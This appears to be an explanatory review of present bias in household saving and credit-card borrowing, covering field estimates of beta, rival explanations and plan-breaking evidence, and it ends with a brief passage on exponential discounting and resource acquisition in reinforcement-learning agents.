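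Consumption is the reward that matters for household saving, but it is hard to study in a laboratory. Experimenters have offered snacks and squirts of juice or soda, which people consume at once, but they cannot provide a month of ordinary consumption. The predicted harm depends heavily on the choice between the two estimates of β. By Maxted's formula, a fully naive household with σ = 2 loses about 0.1 percent of its consumption if β is 0.94, and 2.4 percent if β is 0.75.

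Even a good measure of β would be a weak predictor of what a particular person will do. Cohen and colleagues report that in almost all studies, measures of time preference and self-control explain less than 5 percent of the differences between people in behaviour such as saving. They expect better methods to raise this share only modestly, because many other things affect such decisions.

### How long does "now" last?

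The effort experiments also put an upper limit on how long "now" lasts. In the 2015 study, participants chose more patiently when the sooner work was a week away than when it was due that day. If "now" lasted longer than a week, they would have treated the sooner work as immediate both times and made the same choice. Reddinger's workers made their early decisions only two days ahead and still changed them, so their "now" lasted less than two days.

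Other evidence suggests that the period people treat as the present is even shorter. In a 2018 experiment, Augenblick varied how soon the first tasks began and found that a delay of a few hours greatly reduced present bias. The difference in the money experiments between payment at the end of the session and payment later that day also suggests a shorter period. Sarver's example of a bias towards the near future suggests a longer one, but it concerns money.

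If the present lasts only hours, a model with yearly periods is a poor fit, because everything the household does in the next twelve months counts as immediate. For example, a household might expect in January to receive a bonus in June. In the yearly model, the bonus counts as cash in hand, so the household is as reluctant to commit it to savings as it is to save money it already has. If "now" lasts a day, spending in June and spending next year are both in the future, so the household would gladly commit the bonus in January and be tempted to spend it only when it arrived.

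A model with yearly periods also leaves out overspending within the year. Suppose a household has $3,000 to last 30 days, with logarithmic utility, no ordinary impatience and a β of 0.9 that applies each day to all later days. It spends $111 on the first day and $72 on the last. A model with yearly periods predicts $100 every day, because all 30 days fall within the current period.

The estimate of β also depends on the length of the period. This household spends $1,608 in the first half of the month and $1,392 in the second. An economist who saw only these two totals and treated each half as one period would estimate β at 0.87, when the true daily value is 0.9. If the true daily value were 0.7, the estimate would be 0.60. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that this problem matters a good deal under present bias but hardly at all under exponential discounting.

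The length of the model's period makes little difference for some households. A family living off a fortune, with a yearly δ of 0.98 and a β of 0.9, spends 2.2 percent of its wealth in a year whether the model's periods are days or years. The error is largest for people who live from payday to payday, because they spend most of what they have within a single period. Economists who estimate β from household finances often use periods of a quarter or a year, so an estimate below the laboratory value does not by itself show that people are more biased in their own finances than in experiments.

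## How strong is present bias in household financial data?

Many American households owe money on credit cards while building up wealth in houses and pensions. A β below 1 with a δ near 1 can produce this combination, as the 2001 simulations showed with β set at 0.7. Economists can also estimate the β that best explains households' actual debts and savings. Laibson, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this in *Estimating Discount Functions with Consumption Choices over the Lifecycle* and got 0.53, far below most laboratory values. The *Review of Financial Studies* published the paper in 2026, but the details below come from the December 2023 draft, which has the same estimates as the published abstract.

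### Sixteen facts about debt and wealth

Laibson and colleagues used data from the Survey of Consumer Finances for 1995 to 2013. They studied households whose head had finished high school but had no college degree, which make up 57 percent of the survey. They excluded business owners and households without a credit card, then calculated four numbers for each of four age groups.

| | Age 21–30 | 31–40 | 41–50 | 51–60 |
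|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share carrying card debt from month to month | 64% | 63% | 59% | 50% |
| Average card debt, relative to average income | 11% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| Wealth of households with card debt, in years of average income | 1.22 | 1.87 | 3.38 | 4.65 |
| Wealth of households without card debt | 1.66 | 2.80 | 4.61 | 8.07 |

Half of the households in their fifties were paying credit card interest, yet these borrowers had wealth equal to 4.65 times average income. Across the whole sample, more than 80 percent of wealth was in homes, pension accounts and vehicles.

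Laibson and colleagues adjusted these figures. They doubled the card debt that people reported to the survey, because lenders' records show about twice as much. They excluded debt with an interest rate of 5 percent or less, which is mostly promotional. They also adjusted every household to resemble a couple born in the early 1980s, because card use has grown from one generation to the next. Nobody born then had reached 50 by 2013, so the last column is partly an extrapolation.

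### Searching for the best values

The method of simulated moments finds the preferences that best reproduce a set of summary statistics, which economists call moments. Laibson and colleagues first used survey and census data to estimate income, family size and credit limits for their simulated households. In the model, after inflation, liquid savings earn 2 percent a year, card debt costs 11 percent, and an illiquid asset resembling a house or pension pays 5 percent. Selling that asset costs nearly half its value at age 20, a quarter at 50 and 13 percent at 60. Households are naive and make decisions once a year.

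Next they picked trial values for β, δ and σ and computed what a household with those preferences would do at every age and level of wealth. They simulated 10,000 such households, calculated the same sixteen numbers for them and compared the results with the table. Then they tried other values until the gap was as small as possible.

To measure the gap, they divided each error by the standard error of the survey figure, squared the result and added up all sixteen. For example, with β fixed at 1, meaning no present bias, the best model predicts that 30.9 percent of households in their twenties carry card debt. The survey figure is 64.0 percent with a standard error of 2.1 points, so the model misses by almost 16 standard errors, which adds about 248 to the total. With present bias, the model predicts 60.5 percent, which adds about 3.

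The best fit has a β of 0.53 (standard error 0.11), a δ of 0.99 and a σ of 1.9. Its total score is 77. The best exponential model has a δ of 0.96, a σ of 1.5 and a score of 760.

| | Data | β = 0.53 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry card debt, age 21–30 | 64.0% | 60.5% | 30.9% |
| Carry card debt, age 51–60 | 50.3% | 47.5% | 25.7% |
| Average card debt relative to income, age 51–60 | 10.4% | 11.6% | 3.4% |
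| Wealth of borrowers, age 51–60 | 4.65 | 4.72 | 3.81 |
| Wealth of non-borrowers, age 21–30 | 1.66 | 2.32 | 2.02 |
| Wealth of non-borrowers, age 51–60 | 8.07 | 7.48 | 5.36 |

The present-biased model does worst on young households without card debt, who are richer in the simulation than in the survey. That error accounts for about a third of its score.

### Debt or wealth, but not both

An exponential household has a single δ for both borrowing and long-term saving. If its income and spending are steady, it will borrow at 11 percent only if δ is below 0.90 and hold an asset that pays 5 percent only if δ is above 0.95, so no single δ can explain both. Incomes do vary, and a patient household may borrow on its card in a bad year, but too few households do so to match a survey in which more than half of households under 50 carry card debt.

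With its estimated δ of 0.96, the exponential model fits the data on household wealth better than the data on debt. About three quarters of its misfit score of 760 comes from the four figures for the share of households that borrow. A model with present bias, with β at 0.53 and δ at 0.99, fits both wealth and debt much more closely.

Laibson and colleagues show the conflict on a map of possible values for β and δ. They outline one area where the simulated debts are close to the survey and another where the simulated wealth is. The areas overlap when β is low and δ is high, and move apart as β approaches 1. This happens because illiquid assets pay off over a longer time, so δ affects them more than it affects card debt.

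They use the same map to explain their estimate of σ. A higher σ makes households more cautious, so they borrow less. It also makes them less willing to give up spending now for more later, so they build up less wealth beyond what they need for emergencies. Both effects move the two areas further apart, which counts against a high σ. But a higher σ also makes the simulated numbers less sensitive to β and δ, which makes each area larger. The estimate of 1.9 balances these effects.

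Laibson and colleagues tested whether the borrowers and the savers are simply different people by simulating a population in which everyone has a β of 1 but δ varies from person to person. The score improved to 364, still far above 77. The impatient members borrow, but they save too little, and in their fifties their wealth is only 2.4 years' income instead of 4.65.

### How precise is the estimate?

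The standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for β of roughly 0.31 to 0.75. The whole interval is well below 1, but the harm from present bias remains very uncertain. By Maxted's formula, a fully naive household with σ = 2 loses 14 percent of its consumption if β is 0.53, 2.4 percent at the top of the interval, and 63 percent at the bottom. These losses are only a rough guide, because Maxted's formula is for continuous decisions and the estimate is for yearly ones.

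Even this interval is too narrow, because it assumes the model is correct apart from the values being estimated. A statistical test rejects that assumption for both models. If the present-biased model were correct, the test statistic would rarely exceed 28, but it is 97. For the exponential model, the threshold is 29 and the statistic is 301. A correct model's estimates should also change little when some of the facts are left out, but here they change a good deal.

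| Facts left out | Estimated β |
|---|---|
| None | 0.53 |
| Share of households with card debt | 0.66 |
| Average card debt | 0.53 |
| Wealth of households with card debt | 0.27 |
| Wealth of households without card debt | 0.41 |
| Everything about card debt | 0.76 |
| Everything about wealth | 0.48 |

Laibson and colleagues acknowledge that the model's households invest in the illiquid asset mainly in high-income years, whereas many real families build wealth through fixed monthly mortgage payments.

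They report that β stays between about 0.3 and 0.8 under most other assumptions. A few changes take it lower, such as doubling the variance of income shocks, which reduces it to 0.21. Assuming sophisticated households with σ = 2 gives 0.57, though the erratic solutions described earlier make this figure less reliable. In an earlier version of the study, Tobacman, Laibson and Repetto used partly different facts, including how closely spending follows income, and estimated a discount rate of 40 percent a year in the short run and 4.3 percent in the long run. Those rates correspond to a β of about 0.7. The evidence that β is below 1 is therefore much firmer than the evidence that it is 0.53.

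The model also predicts how households spend windfalls, which was not used to estimate it. In the model, households in their twenties spend an average of 31 percent of a $1,000 windfall within a year, and households in their fifties spend 13 percent. Research on lottery winners has also found that older people spend less of their winnings. This is mild support for the model, because any model in which people have more accessible wealth as they age would predict something similar.

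### Is the card rate 11 percent or 6?

The estimate of β depends heavily on interest rates. In 2014, Greg Kaplan and Giovanni Violante published a model in which households without present bias borrow as much as real ones. After inflation, card debt in their model costs 6 percent a year, illiquid wealth returns 6.3 percent and liquid savings lose 1.5 percent. When Laibson and colleagues put all three rates into their own model, their estimate of β rose to 1.04, which implies no present bias.

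| Card rate | Return on illiquid wealth | Return on liquid savings | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.6% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| 9.4% | 5.3% | 1.2% | 0.59 |
| 8.3% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0.78 |
| 7.1% | 6.0% | −0.6% | 0.94 |
| 6.0% | 6.3% | −1.5% | 1.04 |

(The first row differs from 0.53 because these simulations, like Kaplan and Violante's, leave out the wish to leave money to heirs.)

β depends mainly on the gap between the first two columns. If a card costs 6 percent and a house returns 6.3 percent, a patient household loses nothing by keeping the house and putting its groceries on the card. If the card costs 10.6 percent and the house returns 5 percent, the household loses more than five cents a year on every dollar it borrows instead of withdrawing from its investments. Small changes to a single rate have little effect on β. With the card rate at 9 percent and everything else as in the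 main model, β is 0.50, and at 12 percent it is 0.54. Raising only the return on illiquid wealth to 6.6 percent gives 0.56.

The household data cannot show which set of rates is right, because the present-biased model in the first row (score 164) and an exponential model with the rates in the last row (score 172) fit about equally well. Choosing between them requires evidence on the rates themselves.

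Laibson and colleagues measured the 11 percent rate by taking the Federal Reserve's figures for card interest and subtracting inflation and the share of card-holding households that go bankrupt, since bankrupt borrowers do not repay in full. Kaplan and Violante instead assumed that β was 1 and chose the card rate that made their simulated households borrow the observed amount. Their 6 percent is therefore the rate at which exponential discounting would match observed borrowing, and using it as evidence against present bias would be circular.

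However, the deduction for bankruptcy may be too small, because households that go bankrupt probably owe more than the average cardholder and some borrowers default without going to court. Even so, the last two rows of the table apply only if the real cost of borrowing is 3.5 to 4.6 points lower than the measured one and the return on houses and pensions is also higher. For a borrower who repays in full, 11 percent is the more realistic figure.

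Beliefs about returns may matter as much as the returns themselves. If exponential households wrongly expect the illiquid asset to pay 10 percent when it pays 5, the model's score falls from 760 to 148, because they are reluctant to sell an asset that they think earns almost as much as the card costs. Laibson and colleagues call this analysis preliminary, but it means that a family that is very optimistic about house prices could look present-biased in the data.

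### Who the sample leaves out

The estimate applies to households with a credit card, which Laibson and colleagues estimate to be about 65 percent of American households. Households without one have no card debt, but many use payday lenders and other expensive credit that the survey records poorly. Banks have refused some of these households and others avoid cards on purpose, so it is hard to say whether including them would raise or lower β.

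Using the same method, Laibson and colleagues estimate β at 0.69 for households whose head did not finish high school and 0.79 for those headed by college graduates. The standard error for graduates is 0.22, so this group may have no present bias. The share of graduates carrying card debt falls from 51 percent in their twenties to 22 percent in their fifties. The model's assumptions also suit graduates less well, because it starts every household's working life at 20.

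### Evidence from other behaviour

Economists have fitted similar models to other decisions. The next table shows the main estimates that Laibson and colleagues cite alongside their own. One comes from a field experiment with tax refunds, and the rest come from models fitted to people's everyday behavior.

| What the estimate is based on | People studied | β |
|---|---|---|
| Card debt and wealth | High-school graduates with a card | 0.53 |
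| Spending during unemployment | People receiving unemployment benefits | 0.5 for a quarter, 0.9 for the rest |
| Payday borrowing (2018 study) | Payday borrowers | 0.50 |
| Payday borrowing (2022 study) | Payday borrowers | 0.74 to 0.83 |
| Length of unemployment and lowest acceptable wage | Workers with low incomes | 0.40 |
| The same | Workers with high incomes | 0.89 |
| Length of unemployment | Hungarian job seekers | 0.58 |
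| Use of welfare programmes | Welfare recipients | 0.36 |
| Field experiment with tax refunds | Households with low incomes | 0.34 |
| Date of filing a tax return | Households with low incomes | 0.86 |

The second row comes from *Consumer Spending during Unemployment* (Ganong and Noel, 2019), which uses bank account records to study household spending when unemployment benefits run out. This is a good test because people know in advance when the payments will stop. A household that looks ahead will cut its spending gradually and put some money aside. This doesn't require a loan, so a lack of credit cannot explain a failure to prepare. Ganong and Noel found that spending fell sharply when the benefits ended.

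A household with a β of 0.5 behaves roughly this way, spending its benefits as they arrive and cutting back only when they stop. But if everyone had a β of 0.5, spending would have fallen by more than it did, both when unemployment began and when benefits ended. When Ganong and Noel required everyone to have the same β, the best estimate was 1. A model in which a quarter of people had a β of about 0.5 and the rest had a β of about 0.9 fitted much better.

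The average β in that mixture is 0.8, but using this average understates the harm. By Maxted's formula, a fully naive household with σ = 2 and a β of 0.8 loses 1.4 percent of its consumption. In the mixture, the quarter of households with strong bias lose 17 percent and the others lose 0.3 percent, for an average of about 4.5 percent. The main estimate of 0.53 may also combine households with very different values of β, since the model gives them all the same one.

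The two payday loan studies are harder to reconcile. Paige Skiba and Jeremy Tobacman estimated a β of 0.50, and Hunt Allcott and colleagues later put it between 0.74 and 0.83, although both studied payday borrowers. Data on low-income tax filers also give a fairly high β, 0.86. Differences in method evidently explain much of the spread in the table.

### Linking experiments to card debt

All of these models infer present bias from the behaviour they are trying to explain. Stephan Meier and Charles Sprenger measured it separately in *Present Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010). They had people choose between real payments at different dates and matched the choices to each person's credit report and tax return. People who made present-biased choices were more likely to have card debt, and owed significantly more. The comparison controls for disposable income, other personal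 characteristics and how much credit people could get.

The study uses choices about money, which have the weaknesses described in the previous section, and debt may have affected those choices. Someone who pays high interest on a card has good reason to want a payment early. But that reason is just as strong when both payment dates are in the future, so it should lower her measured δ and not change β. An urgent bill this week, however, would lower her measured β. The result therefore supports a link between present bias and card debt but doesn't show how much of the debt is due to the bias.

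### Why are field estimates lower than laboratory ones?

Estimates of β from laboratory experiments are usually around 0.9 for effort and closer to 1 for money, but many field estimates are near 0.5. Part of the gap probably comes from the length of the model's periods, because the same interest rate deters a present-biased household less if it decides more often. A household with a steady income, no savings and a δ of 0.99 a year starts borrowing at 11 percent only if its β is below 0.91 when it decides once a year, but at any β below 0.99 when it decides every month. Laibson and colleagues chose yearly periods to keep the computation manageable, and they expect that shorter ones would bring β closer to 1. Period length cannot explain the whole gap, because Ganong and Noel used monthly periods and still found a β of about 0.5 for a quarter of people.

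The participants also differ. Many experiments recruit university students, while several field studies look at people who take out payday loans or receive welfare. Present bias probably leads some people to take out payday loans, so payday borrowers should be more present-biased than the general population.

In a field model, the estimate of β also reflects any reasons for borrowing that the model omits. Many households, for example, carry card debt while keeping cash in the bank that could pay off some of it. The main model assumes that households don't do this, but these households are still counted as borrowers in the data. Laibson and colleagues accept that the reasons economists have suggested for this habit may explain some of the borrowing that their model attributes to present bias. Field estimates therefore probably exaggerate the bias. Experimenters can exclude many such influences,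 but only by studying small and unusual decisions, such as when to transcribe Greek letters. Laboratory estimates based on money probably understate the bias.

### Do poorer people have a lower β?

In a 2008 study of job search, Daniele Paserman estimated β at 0.40 for low-income workers and 0.89 for high-income workers. Benjamin Lockwood reviewed the literature in 2020 and arrived at similar values of 0.5 and 0.9. If these figures are right, present bias could explain a large part of the undersaving among poorer households and very little among richer ones.

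Present bias may itself keep people poor. A worker who puts off looking for a job stays unemployed longer, and one who spends everything she earns has nothing to invest in training or a house. In Ganong and Noel's model, people with strong bias make up a quarter of the population but a third of those still unemployed in the fifth month, because they search less than they had planned. A study of the long-term unemployed would therefore find a lower average β than in the whole population, even if unemployment had no effect on anyone's preferences.

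Hardship may also look like present bias, because if a model leaves out urgent bills, the borrowing they cause will lower its estimate of β. But a model that understates the risks that poor families face and prepare for will overestimate β. In the main model, riskier incomes make households save more as a precaution, so it takes an even lower β to explain why they still borrow. Doubling the variance of income shocks therefore reduced the estimate to 0.21.

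The pattern is also inconsistent across studies. In the estimates by education, people without a high-school diploma have a higher β than high-school graduates (0.69 against 0.53), although the standard errors are large enough that the difference could be chance. Estimates for people with low incomes range from 0.34 for tax refunds to 0.86 for tax filing, a slightly wider gap than the one between low and high earners in Paserman's estimates.

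## Could something else explain the same low saving?

A household can lack cash or wealth for several reasons even if it never changes its mind. Economists often cannot tell which reason applies from its spending alone, so they also look at what people planned to do and whether they will pay to restrict their own choices.

### Impatience and high returns

A household that is simply impatient, with a low δ, should have little housing and pension wealth as well as little cash, and should be about as poor as it expected to be. Letting δ differ between households, so that patient ones own the houses and impatient ones owe the card debt, does not fully explain the pattern, because the impatient borrowers in Laibson and colleagues' simulation held too little wealth to match the data.

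The households in Kaplan and Violante's model are patient but hold little cash because other assets earn more. Suppose a bank account pays nothing, a house returns 5 percent, and a household values next year's utility at 1/1.05 of this year's, so the return on the house exactly offsets the discounting. With log utility, the household gains from putting a dollar in the bank only if it would otherwise spend at least 4.8 percent less next year than this year. It accepts smaller drops in spending and keeps its savings in the house. It can therefore own a lot and still spend each year's pay as it arrives.

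If bank deposits earned as much as houses, this household would keep some cash in reserve, while a present-biased one would still tend to spend its cash down. This household also has little reason to carry card debt when the card's interest rate is higher than the return on the house, so estimates of β depend on the card rate.

### Temptation without a change of mind

In 2001 Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer proposed a theory in which people feel temptation but their preferences stay consistent over time. A person who chooses x when the most tempting available option is y gets

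u(x) − [v(y) − v(x)],

where u is the ordinary benefit of an option and v is its pull. The part in brackets is the effort of resisting.

Suppose saving a bonus has a benefit of 10 and no pull, while spending it has a benefit of 6 and a pull of 3. Saving is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and spending is worth 6, so she saves. But she would give up as much as 3 units to have her employer pay the bonus straight into a pension, where it could not tempt her. If the pull of spending were 5, saving would be worth only 5, less than the 6 from spending, so she would spend the bonus.

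Temptation also makes cash less attractive to Gul and Pesendorfer's person, because money left in the bank will tempt her again next month. She therefore holds little cash and likes assets she cannot easily spend, much as a sophisticated present-biased household does. But she will pay to remove even an option she would have turned down, whereas a sophisticated person in the simple beta-delta model pays to remove an option only if she expects to give in to it. Gul and Pesendorfer's person also foresees her own choices correctly, so their theory does not explain why people fail to carry out their plans.

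### Underestimating compound growth

Many people expect savings to grow in a straight line. At 5 percent a year, $1,000 becomes $4,322 after 30 years, but someone who assumes it grows by $50 every year expects $2,500.

This mistake makes saving look less rewarding, but it does not always reduce saving. Suppose a household with no ordinary impatience divides 100 between spending today and spending 30 years from now. If σ is 0.5, the mistake reduces its saving from 81 to 71. If σ is 1, it saves 50 either way. If σ is 2, the mistake raises its saving from 32 to 39, because the household thinks it must put more aside to have enough later. A worker who expects future wages has a further reason to save less, because those wages seem worth more today if she thinks money grows slowly.

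In the survey by Goda and colleagues, people who underestimated compound growth did have smaller retirement balances. But their savings should grow faster than they expect, whereas naive present-biased savers should end up with less than they planned because they contribute less than they intended.

### Two households with the same spending

The household that had 120 to last from January to March planned to spend 60, 30 and 30, but spent 60, 40 and 20. A second household with the same 120 and log utility might give January a weight of 1, February two thirds and March one third, and keep each month's weight the same as the month gets closer. It would plan to spend 60, 40 and 20, and it would follow that plan because in February it would still give February twice the weight of March. Both households spend the same amounts each month, so nobody could tell them apart by their spending.

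Feigenbaum (2015), in *Equivalent Representations of Non-Exponential Discounting Models*, proves a general version of this result. He studies households whose spending, as a share of lifetime wealth, depends only on their age. If σ and the interest rate are constant, the same spending can come from weights attached to ages or from weights attached to delays. The two sets of weights are the same only under exponential discounting. His households know their future income and can borrow against it freely, so the proof does not cover families who have run out of credit.

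The risk of dying can also produce such behaviour. If someone discounts exponentially but may die before she spends her savings, she gives later years even less weight, and this extra discount grows as death becomes more likely. Feigenbaum finds that if economists describe her spending with weights that depend only on delay, a hyperbola fits those weights much better than an exponential curve.

Low saving early in life is also not a reliable sign of hyperbolic discounting. In Feigenbaum's calibrated model, hyperbolic discounters save more at the start of adult life than exponential discounters in an economy with the same ratio of capital to labour.

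Feigenbaum concludes that economists can use the time-consistent version to judge welfare. By that standard, the three-month household is best off spending 60, 40 and 20, and forcing it to keep its January plan would harm it. But this ignores what the two households wanted in January, which is the only difference between them. Feigenbaum replies that, outside experiments, people rarely have to choose between two future dates. Yet households do so whenever they agree to pension contributions that start next year or set a target for repaying debt.

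### Why β and δ are hard to separate

Present bias and exponential discounting sometimes predict different behaviour, but the difference may be too small to measure. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2020) study sophisticated people who pick from a short list of options each period, such as brands of margarine. They prove that any β and δ can fit the choices perfectly if economists know nothing about how much people enjoy each option.

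To make progress, economists need something that affects a person's future without affecting her enjoyment now. The price of a rival brand may do this if people become attached to the brand they buy. The rival's price changes what she loses by becoming attached to her usual margarine, but not how much she enjoys it today.

With only two periods of choices, this method gives the product βδ but not β or δ separately. A third period helps because, in the first period, she gives the second a weight of βδ and the third a weight of βδ². The table shows how little information the third period may add.

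| | Weight on second period | Weight on third period |
|---|---|---|
| β = 0.8, δ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| β = 1, δ = 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Abbring and colleagues simulated the choices of a million people with the preferences in the first row over three periods, and repeated the simulation 100 times. They recovered the product of β and δ fairly precisely, but their separate estimates of the two varied widely. When they assumed no present bias, they estimated δ at 0.40, as in the second row.

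Data on card debt and housing wealth distinguish the two factors better than data on three periods of shopping, but only under assumptions about interest rates and how households value consumption. Abbring and colleagues suggest that economists look more directly for preference reversals and for people who choose to restrict their later options.

Loan contracts are also uncertain evidence of present bias. In 2010 Paul Heidhues and Botond Kőszegi showed that lenders would offer good terms for early repayment to borrowers who are naive about their present bias, and that these borrowers would then repay late and pay a penalty. Chatterjee and Garrett (2026), in *Competitive Credit and Present Bias*, derive similar contracts for borrowers whose patience varies at random. These borrowers learn each period how much they value the future, and then do what they had planned to do in that case, so their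 preferences are consistent over time.

Lenders in this model offer such contracts even if borrowers know the true odds of being patient. Those borrowers will sometimes repay less than they expected, but their expectations should be right on average. Borrowers who overestimate their future patience will fall short repeatedly. If a borrower is certain that she will be patient, the model is the same as fully naive present bias. A pattern of broken plans is therefore stronger evidence that people misjudge their future patience than that their preferences are inconsistent.

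### Plans to repay card debt

In *Sticking to Your Plan* (2019, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2021), Kuchler and Pagel compare borrowers' plans with their actions. They studied 516 users of ReadyForZero, an American website that helped people manage their debts. The average user owed $13,808 on credit cards, at an interest rate of 16.7 percent. When users joined, they linked their bank and card accounts and entered how much they wanted to reduce their debt each month.

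Over the first 90 days, users planned to reduce their debt by $2,482 on average but reduced it by only $734. A quarter of them increased their debt by $292 or more. The plans predicted repayment better than income, debt or cash did, but each extra dollar of planned repayment was associated with only 25 to 30 cents of actual repayment.

Ordinary impatience does not explain this gap, because an impatient person would have planned to repay less. Unexpected bills explain some of it, but good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out across 516 people if they planned realistically. Ignoring compound interest would matter very little, because someone with the average debt would underestimate three months' interest by about $8.

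The shortfall could still come from general optimism, so Kuchler and Pagel looked for signs of present bias in users' spending. Users spent 6.1 percent more on things like restaurant meals, groceries and petrol in the week starting on payday than in other weeks. Kuchler and Pagel counted only pay periods in which users could have afforded the same spending a week earlier, so a lack of credit is unlikely to explain the difference.

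Kuchler and Pagel also needed to tell naive users from sophisticated ones, though the two groups' lifetime spending is very similar. In their simulations, having more money in the bank reduced the payday jump in spending only for sophisticated people, because only they act more patiently when they have more money. Heavy spending last week could reduce both a user's bank balance and her appetite for another restaurant meal, so they used only the changes in cash caused by rent and other regular bills. They classified about half of the users as sophisticated.

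| Extra repayment per extra dollar planned | Naive users | Sophisticated users |
|---|---|---|
| First 90 days | 18 cents | 55 cents |
| First 180 days | 13 cents | 52 cents |

Income, debt and total spending were similar in the two groups. Kuchler and Pagel argue that optimism, poor planning skills or a loss of income might explain either the broken plans or the payday spending, but not why users' payday spending predicts how well they stick to their plans.

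The evidence only partly fits the theory. In the simulations, naive people with a β of 0.6 fall 92 percent short of their plans, compared with 40 percent for those with a β of 0.8. But among the real naive users, those with larger payday jumps did not clearly repay less. That pattern appeared only among sophisticated users. All the users had sought help with their debts, so the study cannot show how common broken plans are among households generally.

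### Households that learn from experience

*Reinforcement Learning and Consumption-Savings Behavior* (Kaplowitz, 2026, revised from a 2025 paper) studies households that make mistakes for a different reason. They discount exponentially but do not know how likely they are to lose their jobs and cannot work out the best plan. They rely on reinforcement learning, a computer science method in which a decision-maker learns from the rewards that follow its choices.

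Each household keeps an estimate of its future well-being at each possible level of savings. Every quarter, it saves the amount that maximizes current utility plus discounted future well-being. Once it learns its next income, it compares its new prospects with its earlier estimate and moves the estimate partway toward them. All households start with nearly correct estimates, so later differences in spending between households with the same income and wealth come from experience.

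When someone in a household loses a job, the household is worse off than it expected, so it lowers its estimate of how well off it would be with a given amount of savings. It lowers the estimate most for amounts close to its current savings and less for much larger amounts. Saving a little more then seems to make a bigger difference, so the household spends less. But the benefit of each extra dollar saved also seems to fall faster as savings grow, so the household spends a larger share of a big transfer.

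Kaplowitz designed the model to explain two findings about households. Peter Ganong and colleagues studied unemployed Americans who received an extra $600 a week in 2020. Administrative delays meant that some got the money later than others, so the researchers could measure its effect on spending. People who had held little cash in 2018 had an MPC of 0.53, compared with 0.29 for those who had held more, even though the payments had given both groups enough cash to avoid hitting their borrowing limits. Ulrike Malmendier and Leslie Sheng Shen also found that people with more unemployment in their past spend less than others with the same current income and wealth.

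In Kaplowitz's simulation, unemployed households had a marginal propensity to consume (MPC) of 0.50 if they had started with low assets and 0.34 if they had started with high assets. He compares these with Kaplan and Violante's quarterly figures for fully informed households, which are 0.03 in a model with one asset and 0.16 in a model that adds an illiquid asset. His households also spent less after more unemployment, with current income and assets held constant. Simulated households that only overestimated the risk of unemployment also spent less, but their MPC was lower.

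Kaplowitz argues that present bias cannot produce both findings, because it would raise average spending as well as the MPC. He is right that present bias alone does not explain the lower spending after unemployment, since nothing in the beta-delta model makes β rise after a job loss.

But he makes this argument in one sentence and does not simulate present bias. The two findings also concern different groups, since many people with little cash have never been unemployed. A low β could explain why people who used to have little cash spend so much of a transfer, while fear of losing another job could explain why people with past unemployment spend less. Ganong and colleagues attribute the gap in MPC to lasting differences between people, which could be differences in β or in δ.

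The learning model has weaknesses of its own. Kaplowitz simulated only 50 households. The gap in MPC was 0.16 when he grouped them by their starting assets, but only 0.06, not statistically different from zero, when he grouped them by their assets after 15 quarters. It had disappeared after 30 quarters, and most adults have been earning and spending for longer than that. The effect of past unemployment on spending was also much weaker than in Malmendier and Shen's data (a coefficient of −0.04 against −0.28), though Kaplowitz warns that the two may not be directly comparable because his periods are quarters and theirs are two years.

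Even so, the model shows that households can undersave without present bias. Over the 50 quarters, the learning households spent more on average than fully informed ones would have. In a longer run of 240 quarters, or 60 years, most of the systematic error disappeared.

### What would point to present bias?

The table lists observations that would favour present bias over each rival.

| Rival explanation | What would favour present bias |
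|---|---|
| Ordinary impatience (low δ) | People save less than they planned, and prefer to wait when both rewards are in the future |
| δ differs between households | The same household carries expensive debt, builds up long-term wealth and breaks its plans |
| Illiquid assets with high returns | Cash stays low even when bank accounts pay as much as the illiquid asset |
| Temptation (Gul and Pesendorfer) | People give in when they expected to resist, or pay only to remove options they would otherwise take |
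| Underestimating compound growth | People still save too little after seeing correct figures, and pay in less than they planned |
| Random patience | People pay to restrict their later choices even though this costs them flexibility |
| Learning from experience | People break their plans when nothing unexpected has happened, and keep doing so after decades of experience |

People who are naive about their present bias will not pay for commitment, and fully sophisticated people do not break plans they expected to keep. The clearest case of present bias would therefore be someone in between, who pays to restrict her later choices and still spends more than she expected. Kuchler and Pagel observed broken plans but did not test whether users would pay for commitment. In Augenblick and colleagues' effort experiment, hardly anyone paid for it.

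## How would discounting change what an AI agent accumulates?

Economists infer a household's discount function from its debts and savings, but engineers can choose an AI agent's. They usually choose the exponential form, so an agent that accumulates little may be following its original plan. Present bias is only one way an agent could end up with too few resources, and some designs cause the opposite problem, in which the agent keeps saving and never uses what it has.

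### Reward and the effective horizon

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in steps and receives a number called reward after each one. Engineers train it to choose actions that lead to a high total, usually

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. This is exponential discounting, with γ in place of δ. Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, note that reinforcement learning normally keeps this factor constant, while social scientists often let it vary.

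The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which is a common measure of the agent's effective horizon. With γ at 0.95, an endless future has the same total weight as 20 undiscounted steps. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, prefers to count the steps that hold half of the total weight, which gives about 14. By either measure, such an agent plans no more than about 20 steps ahead. Hutter points out that five steps are enough for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess, and that for any horizon, some task needs a longer one.

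An agent still gives some weight to rewards beyond its effective horizon. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 1,000 that arrives in 100 steps counts for 5.9 today, so the agent would give up 5 units now to get it.

Discounting also has the same effect as a constant risk of shutdown. If operators switch off an agent with 5 percent probability after every step, the chance that it is still running t steps from now is 0.95 to the power t. An agent that expects this and does not discount will make the same choices as one with γ = 0.95 and no risk of shutdown.

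### When is a resource worth its cost?

Suppose acquiring a resource lowers an agent's reward by 1 now and raises it by 0.1 at every later step. The resource might be a tool that takes time to build and then speeds up the agent's work. An agent that discounts exponentially by a factor of γ per step values the later gains at 0.1 × γ/(1 − γ), which exceeds 1 if γ is above about 0.91. An agent with γ at 0.99 values the gains at 9.9 and acquires the resource, while one with γ at 0.8 values them at 0.4 and does not.

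The agent in effect compares the resource's return, 10 percent per step, with its own discount rate, 1/γ − 1, and buys if the return is higher.

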